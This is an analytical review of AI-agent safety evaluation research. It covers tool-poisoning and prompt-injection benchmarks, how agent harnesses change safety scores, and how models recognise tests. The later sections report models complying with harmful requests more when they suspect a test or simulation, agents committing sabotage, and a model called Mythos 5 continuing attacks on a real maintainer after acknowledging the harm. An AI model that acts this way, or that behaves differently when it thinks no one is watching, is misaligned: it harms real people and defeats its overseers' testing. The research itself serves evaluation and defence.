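Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account. His table of results lists all 380 under authentication deficiencies, but a server without OAuth may still require a password or key. A better measure of open access comes from one of his four scans, in which 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials, which is still a lot. However, he could scan only the servers he could find and reach, out of an estimated 21,000 or more, and some of those may have offered nothing that needed protection.

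Given these figures, it is risky for a tester to infer the server's permissions from its documentation. The prompt in a context-mode test can state that the agent may see only its own shop's orders. If the real server returns every shop's orders to anyone who asks, the prompt describes a protection that doesn't exist.

*Beyond Identity Governance* (2026), a self-published preprint from the company Cognitive Thought Engine, makes broader claims for tests of this kind. It presents the company's own collection of 209 security tests, which cover MCP, two payment protocols, and a protocol for communication between agents. The preprint reports that a conventional security gateway in front of the server made no measurable difference to the MCP vulnerabilities, and that the pass rate rose from 72% to 100% over three runs.

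These results are one developer's claims about one system, and outside confirmation would make them more useful. The 100% pass rate means that the system now passes these 209 tests, as one would expect after someone fixed the faults they found. The experiments were on a gateway and the software behind it, so they support conclusions about that software better than conclusions about a model's choices, although the preprint describes the framework as testing whether agents make correct decisions under attack. The preprint also gives a plausible warning that security tests written by AI can look valid and still pass an unsafe system. Running each test once against a server with a known fault would expose some of these faulty tests.

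### What security benchmarks execute

Benchmarks for attacks on agents often advertise real tools or real servers, but the kind of test depends on whether anything carries out the model's calls.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested tool poisoning, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a tool's description. They collected the descriptions of 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and prepared 1,312 test cases, each of which adds one poisoned description to the list of genuine ones. In every successful attack, the model misuses a genuine tool and never calls the poisoned one. The average success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The highest rate of explicit refusal for any model was under 3%.

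In MCPTox, Wang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for using simulated environments and say that this threat requires testing against real servers. But they put the tool descriptions into the system prompt, give the model one user request and record which calls it writes and with what arguments. An attack counts as successful if the model writes the harmful call. They don't say outright that no server ran the calls, but neither the procedure nor the scoring needs a server once the descriptions have been collected. MCPTox therefore appears to be a context-mode test with realistic tool schemas.

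The results still have some value. The attack works through the tool description, which reaches the model as text, so a test with real descriptions uses the right input. The 72.8% is the rate at which these models, most of them now old, would attempt the harmful action. A server or harness might have blocked some of those attempts.

AgentDojo carries out the model's calls, and later calls depend on the changes earlier ones made. Owiredu-Ashley therefore describes the tools as having real, checkable effects, while Wang and colleagues call the environment simulated. Both descriptions are fair, because the emails and bank transfers change records that a program can inspect, but those records and the tools exist only inside the benchmark's software. By the definitions used here, AgentDojo is a context-mode test with simulated tools, even though it scores the final state.

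Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, go further towards real conditions. The agent uses real tools on inboxes, web pages and virtual financial accounts that the benchmark creates for each task. Its files and memory persist from one step to the next, so an instruction that an attacker plants early can take effect much later. The benchmark runs on three different agent frameworks and gives each run three separate scores:

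- outcome safety, which is whether harm occurred;
- security awareness, which is whether the agent recognised the attack;
- task utility, which is whether it did the legitimate work.

The separate scores help show why an agent avoided harm, which a single success rate does not. The agent may have recognised the attack, refused the whole task, or got stuck before it reached the dangerous step. Li and colleagues report that agents with safe outcomes often failed to recognise the attack. A supervisor has less reason to expect such an agent to remain safe when the attack changes slightly. The test still uses virtual accounts rather than those of a real bank.

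A tester can also run the attacker's tools through MCP, together with the harmless ones. Malicious instructions can then arrive in a tool's reply or in a false error message, as well as in its description. *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes its own servers, clients and attack scripts, and covers 17 types of attack on three commercial platforms (Claude, OpenAI and the programming tool Cursor). Some attacks worked on all three, while the results of others varied considerably with the application and the model. A test of the model alone would have missed the variation between applications. The protections tested had an average success rate below 30%.

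### Few runs, changing services and unclear causes

The length of each protocol-level run depends on the servers, the harness and the simulated customer. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks the refund rule in fewer than 1% of runs of one situation, the shop needs about 300 runs without a violation, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. At two minutes each, the runs for that one situation take ten hours, or less if the tester can run several copies of the servers.

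Model fees needn't be the main expense. Owiredu-Ashley's 410 scored runs cost less than $15 in total, though they used simulated tools. With real servers, much of the cost lies in building an environment that resets properly. Once that environment exists, tests can be repeated at scale. Microsoft ran 12 models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each, for a total of more than 120,000 conversations.

Repeating each task 20 times showed how consistently the models succeeded. GPT-5.4, the best of the models, completed 65.4% of all runs. It passed 128 tasks (25%) in all 20 attempts and failed 45 (9%) every time. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model completes task i in one run. The average success rate is the mean of the pᵢ, while the expected share of tasks passed 20 times in a row is the mean of pᵢ²⁰. If every task had the same probability of 0.654, that share would be about 0.02%, far below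 the observed 25%. So the model does many tasks reliably and succeeds on others only some of the time.

Two models with the same average can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 each completed about 38% of runs. Opus passed 14% of the tasks every time, compared with 3% for Kimi, but Kimi passed 84% of the tasks at least once, compared with 70% for Opus. With one run per task, they would have looked the same. The difference matters to the shop because a later success doesn't undo a wrong refund, even if only one run in 20 produces one.

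When a full run fails, the cause can be hard to find. Kohl and colleagues call this a main weakness of testing the whole agent from the user's side, and the ThinkingBox results are consistent with this. Microsoft assigned each failed run to one category. On average across the models, 77.5% of the failures began with a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. In 12.1%, the agent made the wrong change, and in 2.5% it never tried to make the required one. The remaining 7.9% were caused by the reply to the customer.

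Microsoft concludes from this that agents need to interpret tool results better and verify the state before they report success. That is sensible advice, but the largest category doesn't show what caused the failures. An agent may fail to recover because the model gave up too soon, the harness cut off the error message, or the server's message was too vague to act on. The tester can use the saved trajectory to narrow down the cause. Sending the same calls from a script shows whether the server repeats the error. Giving the model the recorded history up to the error, followed by a clearer error message, shows whether the wording was the problem.

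Finally, real services change. In Padilla's scans, 193 of the 464 servers he had confirmed on 21 July were unreachable three days later. A benchmark built on public servers like these would soon be impossible to repeat. A shop that uses a few established suppliers has a milder version of this problem, because an update can change a tool's description, an error message or the number of entries per page even if the agent stays the same. Keeping a copy of the server software makes old and new results comparable, but the copy gradually stops matching what customers use. The shop therefore needs to rerun its tests when a supplier updates its service, as well as when the shop changes the model.

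## Separating the harness's effect from the model's

Suppose the shop replaces its agent's model and rewrites its harness in the same month. The agent handled 86% of the test tickets correctly before the changes and 94% after. The new model may be better, the new harness may be better, or the two may happen to suit each other. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and running more tickets wouldn't solve it because the shop changed both parts at once.

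Anyone who compares published scores also has to separate the harness's effect from the model's, since two companies rarely test their models in the same harness. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models that write their tool calls as plain text, which the harness has to parse. If a call contains a stray comma, a strict parser rejects it and a lenient one repairs it, so the same output can fail or succeed. Differences in the harness's other jobs can also change a score that readers attribute to the model.

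### Two models in two harnesses

To separate the effects, the tester runs every model in every harness on the same tasks, with the same scoring, time limits and model settings. The smallest design of this kind has two models and two harnesses. Suppose the shop's old harness made the agent search for the shop's rules, while the new one puts them all in the prompt. The shop runs the two missing combinations and gets these invented results:

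| | Rules found by search | Rules in the prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| New model | 80% | 94% | 87% |
| Average | 83% | 91% | 87% |

The new model scores 6 points higher than the old one when the rules are in the prompt, but 6 points lower when it has to search for them. Changing only the harness would have raised the shop's score by 2 points, and changing only the model would have lowered it by 6.

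Each score y for model m in harness h is the sum of four parts:

yₘₕ = μ + aₘ + bₕ + cₘₕ

Here μ is the overall average of 87. The model effect aₘ is how far a model's own average lies from 87, which is zero for both models. The harness effect bₕ is +4 for the prompt and −4 for the search. The interaction cₘₕ is the remainder, which measures how well a particular model and harness suit each other. For the new model with the rules in its prompt, it is 94 − 87 − 4 = +3, and in the other three cells it is +3 or −3. The squares of the three effects average 0, 16 and 9, which add up to the total variance of 25. The harness therefore accounts for 64% of the variance, the interaction for 36% and the model for none, although a test in either harness alone would have shown one model clearly ahead.

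Real tables also contain chance variation, and interactions are especially hard to distinguish from it. The new harness raised the new model's score by 14 points and the old model's by 2, so the estimated interaction is 12 points, and noise in all four cells affects it. If the cells are independent and have n tickets each, the estimate's standard error is √(Σ p(1 − p)/n), where the sum runs over the four success rates p. With 100 tickets per cell, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 25 points, so there might be no interaction. With 400 tickets per cell, it runs from about 5 to 19. Using the same tickets in every cell usually narrows the interval.

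### Programming scores under different harnesses

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often affects scores more than the choice among models of similar ability. One of its main examples is SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This 9.5-point gap is almost twice the 4.9 points that separate the six leading models in SEAL.

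These figures come from a leaderboard by the company Morph, not a controlled experiment. They also cover only one model, so they can't show whether Claude Code helps every model or particularly suits one from the same company. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the benchmark and judged about 30% of its public tasks broken, so neither score is a reliable measure of programming ability. But broken tasks alone wouldn't explain why the same model did better in one harness.

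Changing the harness can shift scores a lot without changing how the models rank. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran several models in two harnesses on a small version of SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% in one harness to 34% in the other, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude stayed 22 points ahead. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, which suggests that the change didn't affect every model equally.

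Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled grid of three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per cell. The minimal harness passed the whole history to the model and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried after some errors. The full harness added self-checks, detection of repeated actions, and a way to return to an earlier state. These are the average success rates:

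| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved each model by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 5 points at most. Splitting the variance as in the shop's table attributes about 88% of it to the harness, 9% to the interaction and 3% to the model. (The paper instead reports that harness variance is 7.8 times model variance, using averages that include the interaction on both sides.)

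The choice of models and harnesses made a result like this likely. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a public leaderboard, and built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. With one weak model and three good harnesses, the model could easily have had the larger effect. They restrict their claim to comparable models.

The paper also counts six ranking reversals among nine comparisons, but three depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts. It gives no significance test. The grid is good evidence that harness design matters for these models, but much weaker evidence about which model is best in each harness. The 1,800 attempts cost about $216 in model fees, so cost is not a strong reason to test in only one harness.

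### Larger reversals

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested four widely used harnesses with up to four models on six benchmarks. They kept each harness's own prompts and loop but matched the tasks, tool permissions and limits. The models' ranking reversed most clearly on 45 programming tasks, each attempted four times. In the OpenCode harness, MiniMax M3 solved 62.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview 32.2%. In Codex CLI, MiniMax fell to 30.6% and DeepSeek led with 36.1%.

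The evidence that the harness affects the two models differently is stronger than the evidence that it reverses their ranking. MiniMax's lead over DeepSeek in OpenCode became a deficit in Codex CLI, a change of 36 points that is hard to attribute to chance even with only 45 tasks. But the deficit itself was only 5.6 points, or 10 of 180 attempts, and may be chance. A cautious reader can conclude that OpenCode suits MiniMax far better than Codex CLI on these tasks, but not that DeepSeek is the better model in Codex CLI.

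Even the first conclusion doesn't extend to other kinds of work. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over very long inputs, MiniMax scored 87% in Codex CLI and between 13% and 24% in the other three harnesses. Across all six benchmarks, OpenCode was the best harness to share among several models, and it stayed first with any one model or benchmark left out. A company with one model and one kind of task could still do much better with another harness.

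The study also measured how often a run ended normally and left something to score, whether or not the answer was right. On a set of office tasks spread over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 finished every run normally in Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents, another harness, it finished just 53% of its runs normally but scored 59. The study checked whether the model was planning actions but never issuing them. This happened in fewer than 7% of the Codex CLI runs, and those runs scored about the same as the rest, so it can't explain most of the gap. A table of scores for each pairing of model and harness can show which pairs work badly together, but it can't identify the cause.

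### Banking rules in five harnesses

Safety scores could in principle vary less between harnesses than programming scores do, because a rule such as the shop's $100 limit doesn't change with the harness. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested this with a simulated bank. Four open-weight models each handled 156 customer cases in five harnesses, and a program scored their actions. Because the tools were simulated, this is a context-mode test, and it shows that a tester can study harness effects without real servers.

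A correct case is one in which the agent neither broke a rule nor refused something it should have done. The rates were as follows:

| Model | Fixed pipeline | Tool loop | Rules by search | Long customer history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
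| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

In the pipeline, the bank's software makes all the relevant lookups beforehand, and the model makes one decision. The other four harnesses let the model call tools step by step. The last one sends each proposed action and message to a second copy of the same model for approval.

Qwen's results ranged from 82.1% with rules by search, the worst of the four models, to 93.6% with a reviewer, the best of the four. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hardly changed between harnesses. Averaged over the models, the harnesses differed by only 4.8 points, so the averages alone don't show most of the variation in Qwen's results.

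The evidence for variation within a model's results is strong for Qwen (p < 0.001) and nearly as strong for DeepSeek V4 Flash (p = 0.003). The evidence that the harness affects the models differently is weaker. Huyut's test of this interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, so if the harness affected all four models alike, results at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. A clear effect in one model and none in another doesn't by itself show that the models differ, because the second result may only reflect noise. Huyut calls the interaction suggestive, which seems right. The order of the models is also uncertain, since Qwen leads DeepSeek V4 Flash by only one case when a reviewer is used.

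Some of the findings would be useful to the shop. The reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without increasing wrongful refusals, though it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. About a third of cases involving the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan went wrong with or without the reviewer. Huyut suspects the second copy makes the same mistake in counting days. Ordinary code could count them reliably. The pipeline had the highest share of violations in which the agent denied to the customer something it had just done, so the harness can also affect how well an agent's words match its actions.

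The bank is one invented institution, the models are of moderate size, and most of the rules were so easy that the harness could make little difference. Huyut also cites two studies with smaller effects. In one, with six models and mostly question-and-answer tests, the type of harness explained 0.5% of the variance in safety scores, although individual models reacted quite differently. The other found that coding agents committed harmful violations at almost equal rates in three harnesses.

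### Harmful chemistry requests with and without a harness

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a harness as a baseline and then inside five harnesses for scientific work. The table gives the share of undisguised requests that led to at least one harmful answer in three tries. It includes two of the five harnesses.

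| Model | No harness | STELLA | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2% | 4% |

DrugAgent removed most of GPT-5.2's restraint but had no measurable effect on GPT-6-Luna, while STELLA had little effect on any model. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Testing GPT-5.2 on its own would have predicted its behavior badly in DrugAgent and well in STELLA.

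Lee and colleagues also used an adaptive attack, which revises each request in response to the model's answers. They ran it only once per configuration. It succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the model was in a harness. The 2% figure may be misleadingly low, because two simpler ways of rewording the requests succeeded on 20% and 26% with the same bare model. Some harnesses reduced the risk instead. With GPT-5.2, the adaptive attack succeeded on 56% of requests to the model alone but on 36% in the harness CACTUS.

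The researchers don't know which part of a harness causes the increases. Turning off STELLA's external tools or its memory, or Biomni's tools, made little difference compared with the gap between the harness and the bare model. The remaining possible causes are the system instructions, the repeated calls to the model and the way the harness combines them. GPT-5.5 judged every answer, and no chemist checked whether the answers would work. This matters for DrugAgent, which lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 28% and so may answer the harmful requests without giving useful information.

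### Whether stronger models depend more on the harness

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with real software in containers. Each of the 212 tasks contains a risk, such as a package that steals credentials when the agent installs it, and programs check whether the harm occurred. Each task also has a harmless twin, and counts towards the safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four runs, so an agent can't look safe merely because it is incapable. A task counts as harmed if any of its four risky runs causes harm.

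The study ran eleven models in up to five harnesses. It didn't run GPT models in Claude Code or Claude models in Codex, because each harness drops the other company's hidden reasoning when it sends the conversation back. The remaining 51 combinations include the clearest safety reversal in any of these studies, between GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3. GLM caused harm on fewer tasks than Kimi in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness (28.4% versus 39.6%), but on more tasks in Codex (77.0% versus 43.6%). Both gaps between the models are fairly large for about 200 tasks.

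The instructions in Codex may explain part of this. They tell the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, while Mini-SWE-agent has no such text. In one run, Kimi noticed that a change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but then made the change, reasoning that the harness had told it to work autonomously. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. But most models did only slightly worse, or even slightly better, in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, so the instructions don't explain why GLM reacted so much more strongly. Feng and colleagues also switched off the permission checks in Codex and Claude Code, so the rates don't describe either product with its normal safeguards.

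They conclude that the harness matters more for the safety of stronger models than for weaker ones. They base this on individual tasks, where stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to cause harm in one harness but not in another. The overall rates don't show this pattern. Across the three harnesses in which every model ran, the two weaker models' rates varied by 8.3 and 11.4 points. The median variation among the nine stronger models was 5 points, and only two, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, varied by more than 11.4.

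Part of the task-level pattern could come from how often each model causes harm overall. The weaker models caused harm on 81% to 98% of tasks in these harnesses, so few of their results could change from one harness to another. A model that causes harm on half of its tasks will have results that change on many more tasks, even between two sets of runs in the same harness. Only disagreement beyond this same-harness level is due to the harness. It is still plausible that a capable model follows the harness's instructions more closely and so depends on them more, but these results don't establish that.

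### One standard harness or the deployed one

Zhu and colleagues think that comparisons between models need a single standard harness and test environment. It would work like a wind tunnel, which doesn't reproduce real flight but lets engineers compare wings by keeping everything else the same. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools, and the standard would fix the rest. Each revision would have a version number so that nobody compares scores from different versions. Zhu and colleagues reject Claude Code and Codex as the standard because companies tune such products for their own models, so a rival model's score would mostly reflect how well it works with another company's design.

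A standard harness avoids comparing two models in two different harnesses, but its effect can still depend on the model. In the shop's table, either harness could be the standard, and that choice would determine which model won by 6 points. The result is valid if readers take it to mean "better in this harness". Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a standard harness on those terms. They ask testers either to use one harness and describe it in full, or to use several and report how often the ranking reverses.

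Zhu and colleagues go beyond the evidence in suggesting that scores from different custom harnesses would be directly comparable if the harnesses shared the same interfaces for the model, tools and memory. In the grid with three programming harnesses, the improved and full versions used the same tool descriptions and shortened the history in the same way, yet the full version's extra checks and recovery steps raised GLM-5.1's score by 9 points and Kimi K2.6's by 1.5.

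Huyut argues that a bank judging a product should validate the model and harness together, and Lee and colleagues want safety tests repeated whenever the model, instructions, tools or control software change. Zhu and colleagues don't dispute this, but they leave products out of their proposal because which model contributes more in a fixed harness is a different question from which product works best as a whole. Tests in a standard harness can't show which product works best at the shop, since nobody deploys that harness there. When a finished product does well, a good harness may be compensating for a mediocre model, so the result can't show how much the model contributed.

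It is still unclear how well a ranking from a standard harness will hold in the different harness a buyer uses, and the answer depends on how far apart the models are. In the three harnesses where Feng and colleagues tested all 11 models, harm rates put the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Those models range from very unsafe to fairly safe, and no harness eliminated a difference that large. Most of the reversals in these studies involve models that were close together in at least one harness, but GLM-5.3 in Codex shows that a much larger reversal can happen. The shop could reasonably use scores from a standard harness to rule out the weakest candidates, but it should run the remaining ones in its own harness before choosing.

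## Finding out whether the model takes the test for a test

Even a test in the shop's own harness can mislead if the model doubts that the refund is real and acts on that doubt. The doubt can take two forms. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Simulation awareness is its belief that the systems it acts on are not real, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. ("Awareness" here refers to what a model writes, or what researchers measure inside it, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

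### Two suspicions with opposite effects

A refund agent that suspects it is in a safety test has a reason to follow the $100 limit more strictly than usual, so evaluation awareness can make an agent look safer than it is. An agent that believes the payment service is fake has a reason to follow the limit less strictly, because no money can move, so simulation awareness can make an agent look more dangerous than it is. These are only tendencies, since a model might also think it is being tested on skill and break a rule to pass.

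Suppose the agent overpays in 5% of runs when it takes the situation as real, never when it suspects a safety test, and in 20% of runs when it thinks nothing is real. The measured rate is the average of these three rates, weighted by how often each belief occurs. Here are three tests of this same agent:

| Test | Takes it as real | Suspects a safety test | Thinks nothing is real | Measured overpayment |
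|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% of runs | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 3.5% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 30% | 9% |

If the deployed agent always takes its work to be real, the correct figure is 5%. Test A gives this figure only because the two errors happen to cancel. A tester who compared B with C would think one agent was far safer than the other.

Discarding the suspicious runs would give the right answer in this example, but it is risky in practice. A model may suspect a test without writing that it does. Blatant requests also probably arouse more suspicion, so the remaining runs would over-represent the milder cases.

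### Harmful requests without apparent consequences

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, tested whether models comply more with harmful requests when the consequences seem unreal. They used three open-weight reasoning models and 150 pairs of requests for things like a forged university transcript. One request in each pair named a real institution, such as Stanford University, and the other named an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". A model could comply by writing a call to a document tool, and a program searched the output for a filled-in call.

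All three models complied more often when the institution was invented than when it was real. The rates were 69.7% against 36.2% for QwQ, 37.5% against 20.1% for Qwen3, and 20.8% against 12.0% for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. One weakness of this comparison is that a transcript from a university that doesn't exist can hardly deceive an employer, so part of the gap may reflect a sensible judgement that the request does less harm.

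The researchers also changed the models while keeping the requests the same. A judge model marked the passages of reasoning in which a model suspected a test. From the activations in those passages, they trained a linear classifier to tell such reasoning from ordinary work on the task, and it was right about 93% to 95% of the time. The classifier's weights define a direction m inside the network. Abdelnabi and Salem then edited the 800 rows of the model's own weights that pointed most nearly the same way, replacing each row w with w + αm. A positive α makes the model reason more about tests, and a negative α makes it reason less about them. The table shows how often each version complied:

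| Model | Institution | Unmodified | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Increasing awareness raised compliance in every row, though only slightly in Qwen3. Reducing awareness lowered compliance in two models and roughly doubled it in Qwen3. Abdelnabi and Salem infer that suspicion of a test had made Qwen3 comply less. They may be right, but Qwen3 complied more after both edits, and the edits that reduced awareness used values of α up to five times as large as those that increased it. A strong edit could weaken refusals as a side effect. Testing an edit of the same size in an unrelated direction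 would help rule this out.

The edits also changed both kinds of awareness at once. In QwQ, the positive edit raised evaluation awareness from 18% to 58% on one set of prompts, and recognition of the scenario as hypothetical from 32% to 71%. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two changed the behaviour. It is still good evidence that suspicion affects different models differently, so a tester can't correct for it with a single standard adjustment.

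### Three ways to measure suspicion

The simplest measure is to count the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test or a simulation. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and it depends on how much of the reasoning the tester can see. In Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, the transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained its full reasoning, those from Claude Opus 4.8 contained only summaries, and some from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash contained neither. A low count for GPT-5.5 may be partly due to there being less reasoning to read.

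Testers can also ask the model afterwards what it thought the task was for. In a set of simulated security tasks, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) in 2% of runs. When asked afterwards, it named alignment testing as the purpose in 45%. But the question gives the model a reason to look for clues that it may have ignored while working, so testers need to ask the same question after real work too. If the model then suspected a test 40% of the time, the 45% would be weak evidence that it could tell the simulated tasks from real ones.

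The third measure is the realism test that OpenAI and Kissane and colleagues used, in which a judge has to tell a test transcript from a transcript of real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues use a copy of the tested model as the judge. Their "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test as more realistic. They treat suspicion in the tested model's reasoning as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and the judge's ability to tell the transcripts apart as probably closer to an upper bound. The judge has an advantage over a model in the middle of a task, because it can compare the test with a real transcript and has been told that one of the two is a test.

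A high win rate can also mean that the judge is poor. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was both target and judge, the tests won 66% of comparisons before anyone had tried to improve them. Haiku evidently had the wrong idea of what real use looks like. A judge may also recognise a test by its subject alone, since few real coding sessions offer the agent a chance to copy itself to another server. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids this problem because its real and simulated ChatGPT conversations both began with real users. A judge took conversations in the two sets for evaluations at nearly equal rates.

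### DISH and the agent's real harness

DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness, where SWE stands for software engineering) is an add-on to Petri meant to remove the clues that come from an invented harness. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that DISH starts a real coding harness in a sandbox with its own system prompt and tools, so the auditor no longer invents them. The auditor interacts with the agent as a human user would, according to Meridian Labs' *Dish*.

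Ahlqvist and colleagues ran Claude models in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI on 12 coding-agent scenarios and a rephrased version of each. With the rephrased versions, the realism win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. For the other three models it rose by one or two percentage points, which could be chance with so few scenarios. The models mentioned their suspicions about as often as before.

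Much of the setup was still simulated. The auditor invented the situation and played the user, and DISH intercepted messages between the harness and the model to control what the model read. The scenarios also made the tests recognizable as tests, because most involved high stakes, such as pressure to sabotage a competitor's evaluation.

To see how much of the problem came from the scenarios, the researchers took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor recreate the rest of each session, so the task was equally ordinary in the real and simulated transcripts. DISH improved the win rate for three of four models but not for Opus 4.7. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the win rate stayed below 20% with either DISH or the paper's other method. So the simulated surroundings look artificial even when the task is ordinary.

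The other method, critique refinement, works on what the auditor writes. The auditor drafts its next message or tool reply, a copy of the tested model explains what looks artificial about it, and the auditor revises the draft. The copy then picks the version that looks more like real use. With four drafts and two rounds of criticism for each, the win rate across 149 general scenarios rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8. Mentions of suspicion also became rarer. Adding four rounds of criticism to DISH lowered the average score for such mentions in Opus 4.7 from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

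These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because copies of the same model criticised the drafts, chose among them and judged the finished transcript. The auditor may partly have learned to produce what that model rates highly. Even if a model voices less suspicion after it has pointed out every clue it would have mentioned, subtler clues could still affect its behaviour.

### What a fall in measured sabotage can mean

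More realism can greatly change the measured rate of misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues report a finding by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, who audited Gemini agents with Gram, a framework similar to Petri. More realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut the measured rate of sabotage to near zero.

One reading is that the earlier tests overstated the danger. If a contrived scene and a suggestive prompt encouraged the agent to play a saboteur, the old rate measured how it responded to that encouragement. A deployed agent seldom receives such encouragement, so the lower rate would better predict its behavior.

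The other reading is that the agent's tendencies didn't change, and the new tests were just realistic enough for it to mistake them for real use. It would then still commit sabotage if it thought that nothing was real, so the low rate would hold in deployment only while the agent believed its surroundings were real.

Both readings may be partly true. Removing the nudges also changes the task itself, not only its credibility. If the fall comes from having fewer nudges, it is reassuring about agents with neutral instructions, but less so about an agent whose operator tells it to reach a target by any means.

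Greater realism doesn't always reduce misbehaviour. After critique refinement, the average score for concerning behaviour rose in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell in GPT-5.5. Sonnet often refused when the original tests stated a harmful purpose openly, but complied when the same purpose was part of routine work. The number of its transcripts with a high score for this kind of compliance rose from 4 to 19.

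GPT-5.5 improved partly because the refined version put it under less pressure. In one scenario, it monitors emissions at a power station. In the original version, managers order it to cancel a warning, and it learns that a falsified report will reach the regulator within the hour. It overrides the order and sends another alert. In the refined version, nobody gives such an order, emissions stay within the permit and a manager is available. GPT-5.5 raises one authorised alert and refers the rest to management. Because the situations differ, the comparison can't show what GPT-5.5 would do in a convincing version of the original emergency.

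### Mythos 5 and the people it called simulated

A model can also wrongly believe that it is in a simulation. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer and described its targets as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether a belief that it was in a simulation explained the attack. They work at the institute, shared findings with Anthropic, and have given the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for its own review.

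The researchers reran the agent from just before the attack, starting with the summary that had replaced its long history. They removed wording that described real people as simulated and added up to 16 edits, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the agent was on the live internet. They then let the tested model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model wrote the tool replies so that nothing touched the internet. In separate copies, they asked the tested model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of editing.

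After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and lay outside the task. Yet it continued the attack or prepared another in every run, even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still did one or the other in 3 of 25 runs.

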